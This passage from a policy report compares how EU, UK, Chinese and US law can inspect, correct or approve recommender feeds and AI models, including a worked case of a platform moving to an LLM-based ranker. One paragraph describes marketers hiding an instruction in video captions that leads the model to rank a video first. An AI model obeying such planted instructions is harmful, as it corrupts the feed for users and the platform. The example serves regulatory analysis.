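The United States instead tried to change who controls TikTok's feed, leaving the new owners to decide how it works. Congress feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and the app went offline for less than a day. President Trump then postponed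 enforcement several times. The transfer to a joint venture closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline.

Under the arrangement announced then, three groups share the work on the American feed:

| Task | Who does it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The joint venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm on American users' data | The original design comes from ByteDance, reportedly under licence |
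| Checking | Oracle hosts the algorithm in its cloud and reviews the source code | Oracle owns 15% of the venture it checks |
| Control | A seven-member board with an American majority, which also has authority over moderation | ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and TikTok's global business still runs advertising and shopping |

The 2024 law bars the American business and ByteDance from cooperating on running the recommendation algorithm. A continuing licence seems close to such cooperation, but the law leaves the decision to the president, who found that the deal complied.

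Retraining on American data and reviewing the code should make secret interference from China harder, but they cannot rule it out, because an inherited model can have tendencies that nobody notices in the code. The arrangement does much less about the harms the Commission is investigating. The new owners presumably also gain when people watch for longer, and the announced terms did not require them to publish ranking weights or experimental results. Forcing a sale can be a sensible response to distrust of a particular owner, but a regulator would still need inspection powers and design orders to deal with an addictive feed. The venture covers only the United States, so the Commission's cases against ByteDance's European service continue.

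### What an order cannot undo

A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the developer's own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. If 50,000 people have downloaded one and 99% of them delete it when the regulator announces a recall, 500 copies remain, any of which could be shared again or retrained to remove its refusals. People likely to misuse the model would be especially unlikely to delete it, though the recall would still limit commercial use.

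An order also applies only within the regulator's jurisdiction. If the Commission ordered a hosted model withdrawn from the EU, the developer could still sell it elsewhere, and people in the EU could probably reach it by disguising their location. Another company might already have trained its own model on the withdrawn model's answers. An order cannot undo what people did with the model while it was available, such as finding software flaws or stealing data.

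Platforms seem easier to correct, because the company runs the only copy of its feed and can change it for everyone at once. But users may keep the habits and contacts they formed through the old feed, as the experiment on X's algorithmic feed suggests. The recommender also keeps what it has learned. If it spent a year learning that a girl watches weight-loss videos to the end, removing the viewing-time signal may not be enough, because that history could still shape its other predictions about her.

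A regulator can deal with that last problem by ordering the company to delete what the system has learned. The US Federal Trade Commission has done this in several privacy cases. In 2022, for example, it made the company formerly called Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built with data improperly collected from children. A platform could similarly let users start again with an empty profile, or retrain its ranking model without the data from the harmful period, though neither step would undo harm users had already suffered, such as lost sleep.

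### Acting early or late

A late decision can also leave a company better off than if it had obeyed the law. Suppose a harmful ranking feature adds €3 billion a year to the profits of the company with €100 billion in turnover. If the Commission takes 33 months to reach a decision, the feature earns €8.25 billion by then, more than the maximum DSA fine of €6 billion. After the decision, daily penalties of up to €13.7 million would come to €5 billion a year, so keeping the feature would lose money. The company therefore has much less reason to comply before a final decision than after it. Raising the maximum fine or halving the length of investigations would give it more reason to comply early.

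A regulator that acts early on weak evidence will sometimes ban a harmless feature and is more likely to lose in court. The export-control directive against Anthropic took effect within hours, but it cut off customers around the world over a flaw whose seriousness is still disputed. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would carry a similar risk if officials used it without publishing their reasons.

The choice should depend mainly on which mistake would be easier to reverse. *Recital 142* of the DSA similarly describes interim measures as a way to avoid developments that would be hard to reverse through a final decision. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example. If a regulator wrongly delays publication for two months, the developer can publish afterwards, and customers can use the hosted version while they wait. But no later order will help if the regulator wrongly allows publication.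 The interim power for AI models is therefore most valuable just before a developer publishes the weights, so officials need to know the date in advance.

New features on a platform also suit early action, as the TikTok Lite case showed. Acting early on an established feed is harder, because a sudden redesign affects millions of people and the regulator may be wrong about what would help them. The Commission could reduce that risk by applying an interim order to only some users. It might order TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos to a randomly chosen half of its users under 18 for three months, and compare them with the other half. Article 70 does not expressly mention experiments, so TikTok might object, but a limited order is easier to defend as proportionate than one that covers everybody. If the change reduced repetition and late-night use, the Commission could extend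 it to the other half at once and would have better evidence for its final decision. If it made no difference, the Commission could let the order expire.

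## Legal limits, staff and independence

If the European Commission proved a breach, it could order TikTok to stop ranking videos by viewing time. An American regulator that issued the same order might first have to defend it against a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Both regulators would also need staff who could tell whether the company had obeyed, and rules to stop officials from using the order for other purposes.

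### Feeds and free speech

American courts first ask whether a rule restricts speech. If it does so based on the speech's content, they usually apply "strict scrutiny", under which the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It seldom succeeds. A rule that applies regardless of content faces "intermediate scrutiny", which requires only an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech.

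In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting large platforms' freedom to remove, label or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association, challenged both laws, and in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts. NetChoice had brought "facial" challenges, which attack a whole law and not just its effect on one company, so it had to show that the laws' unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with their legitimate ones. Nobody had examined how the laws affected services such as private messaging.

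The majority still said that when Facebook or YouTube applies its own content rules to its main feed, the company makes expressive choices as a newspaper editor does, even if it accepts nearly everything. It added that a state may not override those choices to get a mix of opinions it prefers. But it left open, in a footnote, whether the same is true of feeds that respond "solely to how users act online".

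Lawyers disagree about that footnote. Goldman's *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet* (2024) calls the majority opinion a rousing celebration of free speech online. McBrien (2024) thinks the opinion clearly protects only the enforcement of a platform's content rules, so a platform would have to prove that its other ranking choices are expressive (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*). Masnick and Gellis report in *facial challenge* that the Florida case was still heading for trial in June 2026, five years after the law passed.

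California has tested the open question with SB 976, a 2024 law. It bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", one that selects users' posts using information about the viewer, unless a parent consents. Platforms must also let parents limit a child's daily time on the feed, with a default of one hour. A feed of accounts the child has chosen to follow is still legal.

NetChoice lost most of its challenge to this law too. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the trial court's ruling with one exception. It reasoned that each company had to bring its own evidence because each platform's algorithm is different. The court took a similar approach to California's children's design code in March 2026, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026).

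Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied them preliminary injunctions in August 2026. The companies argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". In the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Edward Davila reasoned that the companies' software predicts what will interest a user from their past behaviour, so the feed is "merely a mirror" and does not express the company's opinion. He distinguished this from removing hate speech, where people at the company have judged that such posts are bad.

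This reasoning is weakest when applied to the ranking formula, because the company chooses how much each predicted reaction counts. X, for example, cuts the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter for every user, whatever that person likes. A platform could argue that such choices are editorial. On Davila's reasoning, an order to promote trustworthy news would therefore be much harder to defend than an order to stop using viewing time, which is fairly safe.

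Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests*, calls the ruling a blow to platforms and to minors who want an efficient way to find lawful posts. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief by three civil-liberties and internet groups that focuses on teenagers' own right to see what other users say without a parent's approval. This objection is stronger than the companies' own because it does not depend on whether an algorithm can express anything. California can reply that teenagers can still find the posts by searching or by following other users.

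Davila also refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal, finding that compliance would not cause the companies irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). California filed its arguments with the Ninth Circuit in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

California has meanwhile gone further with AB 1709, which will ban personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $50,000 per affected child. The maximum fine for 20 children would equal the maximum for a single violation of the state's AI law. *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta sued in November. The company relies on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that, in Meta's view, stops states from punishing a platform for how it displays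 other people's posts.

The government's clearest victory was on ownership, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), where the Supreme Court upheld the law that forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States. The court assumed, without deciding, that the law affected speech. According to the law firm Dorsey, it applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted a foreign adversary's control rather than particular content, and because the law would keep China from collecting sensitive data on 170 million users. The court said its decision should be read narrowly. The decision helps regulators whose reasons are unrelated to what posts say, such as data security or perhaps children's sleep, but it does not settle whether the state may redesign a feed.

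The First Amendment can also limit powers to demand information. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that platforms report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws requiring AI developers to disclose information could face similar challenges. An American legislature that wanted risk assessments like the DSA's would be safer asking for test results and viewing figures than for a company's opinion of controversial speech.

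### Is a licence for a model a prior restraint?

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let the New York Times publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not proved that publication would do serious enough damage. In 1979 a trial judge made a rare exception and stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

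Requiring approval for an AI model is a prior restraint only if releasing the model counts as speech. In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) argues that the First Amendment covers a model's answers because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source. Citing *Moody*, he adds that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data, objectives and safeguards.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's training algorithms as speech, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think courts would probably also protect text that people produce with a model. They do not expect courts to protect the weights, because these are instructions to a machine and no human can read them as an argument. Their main precedent is Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to the requirement that he get a licence before publishing an encryption program. The courts sided with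 him partly because he used his code to communicate with other researchers, but their rulings never became binding law.

Critics answer that a language model's main function is to produce language, so its function and its expression are hard to separate. Training a model to pass a safety test can also change its answers on unrelated subjects. A law can reduce this problem by testing what a model does, such as whether it can break into a test network, which is close to conduct. But a test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen concerns text, so Mark and Scher expect that a court might apply strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win, because the Supreme Court accepted in 2010 that the government could ban even training terrorist groups in the law without proving that an attack was near. A list of forbidden opinions like China's would almost certainly be struck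 down.

Even if a court treated releasing an AI model as speech, a licensing requirement could still be lawful. For that, according to Mark and Scher, the law would need to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, provide access to a court and make the government justify refusing a licence.

The last condition conflicts with the usual purpose of approval, which is to make the company prove that its product is safe. A workable compromise would require the developer to supply the test results and the regulator to defend any refusal before a judge. The regulator could then delay a release for a few weeks if the evidence was unclear, but could not block it indefinitely. Legislatures should understand that this is weaker than medicines law before they promise an "FDA for AI".

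Mark and Scher also stress that Congress would have to grant the power clearly. American courts are reluctant to find authority over matters of great economic and political importance in vague or old statutes, so an agency that tried to build a licensing system from existing powers would probably lose in court.

### The European test

European law also protects expression, but it allows restrictions more readily. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, respect the essence of the right and go no further than necessary. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas. The European Court of Human Rights permits prior restraints but examines them very carefully.

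In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites because of one illegal page. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that in practice makes large platforms filter uploads, because the law also protected lawful posts. The General Court reasoned similarly when it rejected Amazon's challenge to its DSA designation. It accepted that the extra duties, which include offering a feed without profiling, interfered with Amazon's freedom to run its business, but found the interference justified.

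Proportionality gives a European regulator more freedom to act than the First Amendment would, but it also requires the regulator to prove more. If TikTok says that better reminders would protect teenagers as well as a new ranking would, the Commission needs evidence that they would not, and an experiment testing both would help. If, for example, reminders cut late-night use by 1% and the new ranking cut it by 15%, the reminders, though milder, would not be a real alternative.

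### Keeping inspected material secret

A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the regulator with its secrets. The AI Act lets authorities demand only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and requires them to protect the data and delete it once they no longer need it. American federal employees who disclose trade secrets without permission can go to prison for up to a year. These rules deter careless staff but do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the data.

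A regulator that collects secrets from many companies becomes a more attractive target for hackers than any one of them. Hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency in 2020 and leaked documents about a Covid-19 vaccine, some of which they had altered. In 2016, hackers stole company announcements from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and used them to trade shares before the announcements were published. An AI regulator could hold unreleased test results, undisclosed software flaws and methods for defeating safeguards, all of which criminals would want.

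The best protection is to collect less. Model weights should normally stay on the developer's computers, with inspectors working through a controlled connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the connection let out at most 100 megabytes a day, copying the model would take about 55 years. That limit would still allow roughly 25 million tokens of answers a day, which is enough for most tests. Those answers could also help train a rival model, so the rules should ban that use and require every request to be logged. Tests of the model's internal state produce far more data, so inspectors should run and analyse them on site.

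Personal data need different treatment, because even a table of averages can identify someone. If only one 14-year-old in a village uses an app at 3 a.m., a table by village, age and hour reveals her habits to anyone who knows her. Inspectors can work on records without names inside the platform's systems and take away only results for larger groups. They should keep the code that produced those results so that the company or a court can check the results later.

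The regulator should be able to see evidence that contains trade secrets, but access for others should be limited. A judge can read the full file in private, and the company's outside lawyers can see material about competitors if they promise not to share it with their client. The regulator should still publish its conclusions and its reasons.

### Staff and money

The bodies that would use these powers differ widely in size. The table gives a year for each figure that is likely to have changed.

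| Body | Size | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025) | The EU budget |
| Commission's DSA teams | About 120 staff in early 2025, with a target of 200 by the end of that year | Very large platforms and search engines, which paid about €58 million in 2024 |
| Ofcom's online safety group | About 350 staff in late 2023, with 100 more planned | Large online services, through new fees |
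| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (2025) | The taxpayer |
| US testing centre, then the AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million (2024) | The taxpayer |

The staff totals overstate how many people can test a system, because the AI Office also promotes research and industry, and most of Ofcom's group works on subjects other than recommender systems. The American centre has the least money of the five, although it is closest to the leading developers.

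Established safety regulators are much larger than AI regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 2,800 staff and a budget of nearly $1 billion to oversee 94 working reactors, among other duties. An AI regulator does not need an inspector for every data centre, but the specialists it needs are scarcer and the product changes faster. If a thorough evaluation took six specialists ten weeks, a team of 30, each working 44 weeks a year, could complete 22 evaluations a year. Tens of models are likely to meet the EU's compute threshold, so even with a team of that size the AI Office would have to choose which ones to evaluate.

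Low pay is a large part of why regulators struggle to hire technical staff. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, well above normal civil service rates. The general US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, and EU contract specialists start at a basic salary of roughly €4,000 a month. Leading American developers have offered research engineers more than $300,000, excluding shares. Public bodies will not match that for everyone, but one could pay a few dozen essential specialists close to market rates for less than a badly delayed release would cost. The UK institute's recruitment suggests that early access to unreleased models and a public purpose also attract people.

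The usual way to fund a regulator without competing for tax money is to charge the companies it supervises. Under Article 43 of the DSA, the Commission divides its costs among the largest platforms, mainly by number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit. A company with €20 billion in profit pays at most €10 million, and one that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta complained that this left profitable companies to pay for the others.

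In 2025 the General Court ruled for Meta and TikTok, but it did not accept that the fee itself was unfair. It kept the old decisions in force for up to a year so that the Commission could adopt its user-counting method in the proper form. Drafters of future fees can avoid this problem by putting the formula in the law.

Profit would be a poor basis for charging AI developers fees, because some of the most important ones have spent far more than they earned. A 0.1% charge on revenue would raise €20 million from a developer with €20 billion in sales, whether or not it made a profit. Ofcom's fees also depend on revenue, and normally apply to services that earn at least £250 million worldwide. The AI Act has no comparable yearly fee for developers of general-purpose models.

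### Capture by industry and misuse by government

Fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies it supervises. The FDA gets nearly half its budget from industry fees and renegotiates its performance goals with the companies every five years. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting the total itself and requiring the same fee whatever the regulator decides.

A regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees, through its staff and its reliance on companies' technical work as well as through money. Ofcom hired people from Meta, Microsoft and Google for its online safety work because it needed their experience, but staff who expect to return to industry may avoid antagonising companies there. Relying on companies for technical work can be worse. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification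 to Boeing's own employees. Voluntary testing of AI models carries a similar risk, because an institute that publishes harsh findings could lose access to the next model.

One way to keep inspectors independent is to rotate them. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors permanently at each plant but has traditionally moved them after at most seven years. Because AI models change so quickly, evaluators stationed inside a company should probably move every year or two, and wait for a period before taking a job there.

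Governments can also misuse these powers. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, thinks officials who approve models will be tempted to punish companies they dislike, especially since models produce political speech. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how this could happen. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Cato Institute, which supports Anthropic in court, says in *Cato Experts* that the label was retaliation for the company's refusal to change its model and guidelines as the Pentagon wanted. The government may have had legitimate reasons to choose another supplier, but refusing to buy a product is much milder than discouraging others from using it.

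Governments of any political leaning can pressure companies over content. xAI is challenging Colorado's AI law, which it calls an attempt to silence views the state dislikes, and the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* warns that conservative states could copy such a law to suppress different views. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Musk about harmful content. The Commission said its president had not approved the letter. Even if Breton only meant to restate the law, a warning from its enforcer just before a political interview looks like pressure over content.

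The DSA requires national regulators to act with complete independence, but the Commission, its most powerful enforcer, is led by politicians who also negotiate trade deals. Ofcom is more independent of politicians, although the Online Safety Act lets the government direct it to change a code of practice in exceptional cases, such as for reasons of national security.

Capture is a greater danger than misuse where a regulator depends on companies for access and expertise. The reverse is true where a few political appointees can act quickly and in secret, as in the American episodes of 2026. Weakening the regulator would not solve either problem, because a regulator with too few experts has to trust the companies, and a regulator without a clear legal power may turn to an unsuitable one, as the US government did with export controls.

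### Safeguards that a law can include

Londoño opposes FDA-style approval but concludes that even a heavy statutory system would be safer than the White House's informal one, because officials would have to explain themselves. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* makes a related point: without an official account of why the June restrictions began and ended, nobody can tell whether the government had found a new danger or an old flaw in a better model. A law could require reasons and allow an appeal in a few sentences:

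The regulator may refuse approval only if a model fails a published criterion. Within five working days of refusing, it must give the developer written reasons that name the criterion, the test and the result. It must publish those reasons within 30 days, without details that would help an attacker. It may not consider the political viewpoint of a model's answers or any other dispute between the developer and the government. The developer may appeal, and the court must decide within 30 days.

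The criteria for refusing deployment have to be specific enough that the regulator could lose in court for misapplying them. "Completes the agreed network attack in more than 5% of attempts" is specific enough, but "poses an unacceptable risk" would let officials refuse almost anything. The regulator can publish the 5% limit and keep the test questions secret. It should apply the same limit to every developer and record any exception, because favouring one company is easiest when nobody can compare the decisions.

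Deadlines protect companies from indefinite delay, but they can lead to careless reviews. After Congress tied FDA fees to review deadlines in 1992, decisions clustered just before those deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI regulator therefore needs enough staff to finish most reviews early.

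Court review works only if judges can see the evidence. In a case about hacking or biological weapons, the court needs its own technical advisers and a secure way to read classified test results. It should check whether the regulator followed its own criteria and had adequate evidence, without repeating the tests. An emergency restriction could take effect at once but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it.

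A fixed term makes the head of a regulator harder to replace after an unwelcome decision. This protection is weaker in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not shield the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. An American law would have to rely more on published decisions and the courts to protect the regulator's independence. It could also require staff to record every contact with the White House or a company about a pending case.

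Regular reports let a legislature spot patterns that no single appeal would reveal. Each report should list, by company, the number of reviews, refusals and missed deadlines, the average waiting time, and every request from a minister or the president's office. If one developer waits 20 days on average and its main rival waits 60, lawmakers can ask why. A confidential annex can include the security details they need to judge the answer.

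## One system followed through the platform and AI laws

Suppose a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover runs a video platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has designated the platform as a very large online platform. On 1 April 2027 the company plans to replace its feed-ranking software with a large language model that it trained itself, using 2 × 10^25 operations. The model will read each video's transcript and comments and predict how each user will react. The company also has users in Britain and the United States, and a subsidiary runs a version of the platform in China. X has already made a similar change, moving to a recommender based on Grok.

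The model is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations but well below the 10^26 that California, New York and Illinois use. The EU therefore presumes that it poses systemic risk in the AI Act's sense, while the three American states do not regulate it as a frontier model.

### Who acts in the EU

EU law treats the platform, the model and the ranking system built on the model separately. The DSA covers the platform, and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models cover the model. The ranking system is also an "AI system" under the Act, because the definition, which Gardhouse and colleagues quote, includes software that generates recommendations.

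In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to give the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office has the same authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The ranking system falls into both categories. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

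The amended Act also gives the AI Office strong powers over these systems. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Office can withdraw a system from the market, and it can impose a daily penalty on a company that resists of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million in this case. The Office's powers over models don't include the daily penalty or an express right to question staff.

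However, the AI Office would have few rules to enforce with these powers. Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, and the final high-risk list leaves out recommender systems. The main remaining rule is the Act's ban on AI that manipulates people, or exploits the weaknesses of groups such as children, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Office could try to use the ban against an extreme feed, but it would have to prove the harm, and that step has taken years in the Commission's DSA cases.

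The new Article 75 also provides for tests before a system enters the market, but only for high-risk systems that need an outside assessor under the existing rules, such as some that identify people by their faces. The AI Office is now responsible for those assessments, which it must have a notified body carry out at the provider's expense. An ordinary ranking system needs no such test. If the company also used the model to target job advertisements, that use would be high-risk from December 2027, but the company would assess it itself.

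The two laws overlap on risk assessment. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a designated platform is presumed to have met the "corresponding" AI Act duties for a model built into it, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 adds that the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems in these platforms. Officials enforcing the DSA may ask the AI Office for an opinion, and the Office can still investigate AI Act breaches afterwards.

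The meaning of "corresponding" determines how much work the presumption saves the company. The DSA also requires the company to assess and reduce risks, but not to give notice about training compute, keep a technical record of how it trained the model, or protect the model's parameters from theft. The sensible reading is that the presumption covers only the assessment of risks that both laws address. A DSA report on teenagers' sleep, for example, provides no evidence about whether the model could help someone plan a cyberattack. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

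The AI Office is part of the Commission, so one institution enforces both laws. According to the same preamble, however, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the AI Office found test results showing that the new ranking kept teenagers awake, the DSA team would need the company's consent to use them or would have to request them itself.

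### Before the launch

By 1 January 2027, three months before launch, the company has finished training the model. It should already have notified the Commission that the model crosses the compute threshold. The AI Office therefore knows that the model exists, but it probably cannot compel a test while the model is still in development.

The first legally important date may come before the launch. Suppose that on 15 February the company starts an A/B test in which the new model ranks the feeds of 1% of its EU users, or 600,000 people. Before the test begins, the company would be wise to finish its DSA assessment and, if it has signed the code of practice, send the AI Office its model report. The Commission could argue that the model was on the market from that day, which would allow compulsory testing of the model about six weeks before the full launch. The AI Act's exemption for development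 does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which would weaken any reply from the company that the experiment is still part of development.

No EU authority has to approve the launch on 1 April. If the company has skipped its DSA assessment, the Commission can threaten interim measures, as it did with TikTok Lite. But the Commission would first have to learn that the ranking was about to change, and the company doesn't have to mention the feed in its notice about the model or announce an A/B test.

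In Britain, the company must assess the risks of a significant change before making it, but does not need Ofcom's consent. Ofcom could order a test comparing the old and new rankings on invented profiles. The UK AI Security Institute could examine the model itself only if the company agreed.

In China, the subsidiary could launch a model that only ranks videos and file the algorithm afterwards, a step close to registration. If users could also ask the model why they were seeing a video, it would become a generative AI service, and the subsidiary might wait months while officials tested its answers in a process close to approval.

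The company would not have to tell any American authority about the new ranking, because the federal testing framework is voluntary. California's ban on personalised feeds for under-16s would apply from January 2027 whatever software ranked the videos, unless a court blocked it in Meta's lawsuit.

### The year after the launch

In July 2027, an employee leaks test results suggesting that the new ranking has increased late-night viewing by under-18s. In the EU, the DSA team handles the case because harm to minors is a systemic risk under the DSA. The team can demand the full results and order the company to give it access to the ranking system. Ofcom can do much the same in Britain. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could investigate if the company had misled parents about its safeguards.

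In September, marketers discover that they can raise a video's score by hiding in its caption an instruction to rank it first. Older ranking software would have ignored the instruction or treated it as ordinary text, but a language model may follow it. Both EU laws could apply, because the DSA requires platforms to consider deliberate manipulation of their services, and the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to test how the model responds to attacks. Different parts of the Commission could each ask the company for the same logs.

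In October, thieves copy the model's parameters. The EU code gives the company five days to report the theft to the AI Office. The DSA and the Online Safety Act impose no similar duty, and the American state AI laws exclude this model.

By April 2028 the Commission could have made commitments binding or ordered interim measures, but it is unlikely to have reached a final decision. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) estimates that a DSA investigation usually takes 18 to 24 months. At that pace, an investigation opened in August 2027 would lead to a decision between February and August 2029. The Commission's cases about addictive design have already taken longer than 24 months. Chinese officials could act much sooner, since they can order the subsidiary to correct its algorithm or suspend part of the service without a comparable procedure.

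### The powers side by side

The table applies only to this ranking system. The EU and UK fines assume that all €20 billion of the company's turnover counts.

| Power | DSA | AI Act | UK Online Safety Act | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Risk report before launch, if the change is "critical" | Notice of the model; model report under the code | None; the company keeps its own assessment | Filing within ten working days after launch | None |
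| Information | Documents, data and explanations | The same, for the model and the system | The same, with a named manager responsible | Logs, data and technical help | Mainly through investigations and lawsuits |
| Inspection | On site or remote | Tests of the model once on the market; inspection of the system | Ordered tests, remote viewing and site visits | Official checks of the algorithm | No routine power |
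| Approval | No | No | No | No, unless the model also answers users | No |
| Correction | Interim measures; order to end a breach | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Required steps; court restrictions on the service | Correction or suspension | Court orders and settlements |
| Maximum fine | €1.2 billion | €600 million, or €1.4 billion for a banned practice | €2 billion | 100,000 yuan (about €12,000) under the recommendation rules; other laws allow more | Up to $50,000 per affected child under California's feed ban |

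None of the regimes requires approval for a system that only ranks videos, even when the model behind it is large enough for the EU to presume a danger. None requires the company to keep its old ranking system in working order either. Both EU laws let officials order the company to preserve data and documents, but the company could not simply switch a stored copy of the old software back on. If it dismantled the old system in May and the Commission ordered it to go back in December, rebuilding could take months. A law could require platforms to keep the previous version ready for a set period after replacing it, for example six months.

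The EU's powers overlap most on requests for information, and the maximum fine for a misleading answer depends on which team asked and what it asked about. This company could be fined up to €200 million if the DSA team had asked, or if the AI Office had asked about the ranking system, but up to €600 million if the AI Office had asked about the model. The Commission could reduce the confusion by sending a joint request that cited every legal basis it relied on. Each team would then have asked for the answer, so they probably would not need consent to share it. If both teams then fined the company for the same conduct, they would have to keep the total proportionate.

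Some harms fit neither law's definition of systemic risk. Tech Policy Press' *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* finds many similarities between the two laws, and both list much the same kinds of damage, such as harm to public health and fundamental rights. They differ in what has to cause the damage. The DSA's duties depend on the size of the service, while the AI Act covers risks that come from the abilities of the most advanced models. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) criticise both laws for relying on narrow or ambiguous ideas of systemic risk.

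Suppose the company licenses its ranking system to ten small platforms, each with 5 million users in the EU, and the system keeps teenagers on all of them awake. Together the platforms have up to 50 million users, but none has 45 million, so none has to assess systemic risk under the DSA. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk would probably not cover the harm either, because much simpler software can also keep people watching. The DSA's general rule on protecting minors would still apply to all but the smallest companies, but nobody would have to study the combined effect. Under the AI Act, the AI Office would supervise the company that supplies the system, while national authorities would supervise the platforms that use it.

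### What each kind of law could borrow

Platform law should first borrow the AI Act's requirement of early notice. A company about to replace its ranking model could send the regulator a one-page notice, and the regulator could then ask for an A/B test plan while there was still time to change it. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents would also be useful, and so would its rule that lets the Commission make a developer switch off logging during tests. The logging rule would help because a platform that can identify inspectors' test accounts can show them a better feed.

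Under the AI Act, only officials and the experts they appoint can compel access to a model, whereas the DSA gives independent researchers a legal route to a platform's data. That route has been slow, but it lets researchers study questions that officials have not thought of. AI law could create a similar route, starting with anonymised usage records and past test results, which are less risky to share than a model's parameters. The AI Act could also require yearly independent audits of the developers of the most capable models, as the DSA does for very large platforms.

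### Chatbots and AI search as designated services

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that falls under the DSA's strictest rules and has nearly the same duties as a very large online platform. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to reach this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). As of early December, the designation stood and the extra duties had not yet begun.

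ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU by October 2025 and 159.1 million by the time of the designation. Both figures are far above the threshold, so the dispute was over whether a chatbot is a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's article argues that a written answer is another format, and that any other reading would put form above function. The legal scholar Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are really search, and that elaborate answers are different even when they start from a search.

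The Commission could have tried to call ChatGPT a platform instead. As Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, that label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are other people's content. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for material their users upload, so OpenAI could then have claimed that protection for text its own model had written.

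The search label avoids that problem but leaves it unclear which uses of ChatGPT the designation covers. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". The DSA's extra duties should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election. They may not apply when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for, even though that discussion could influence the vote more.

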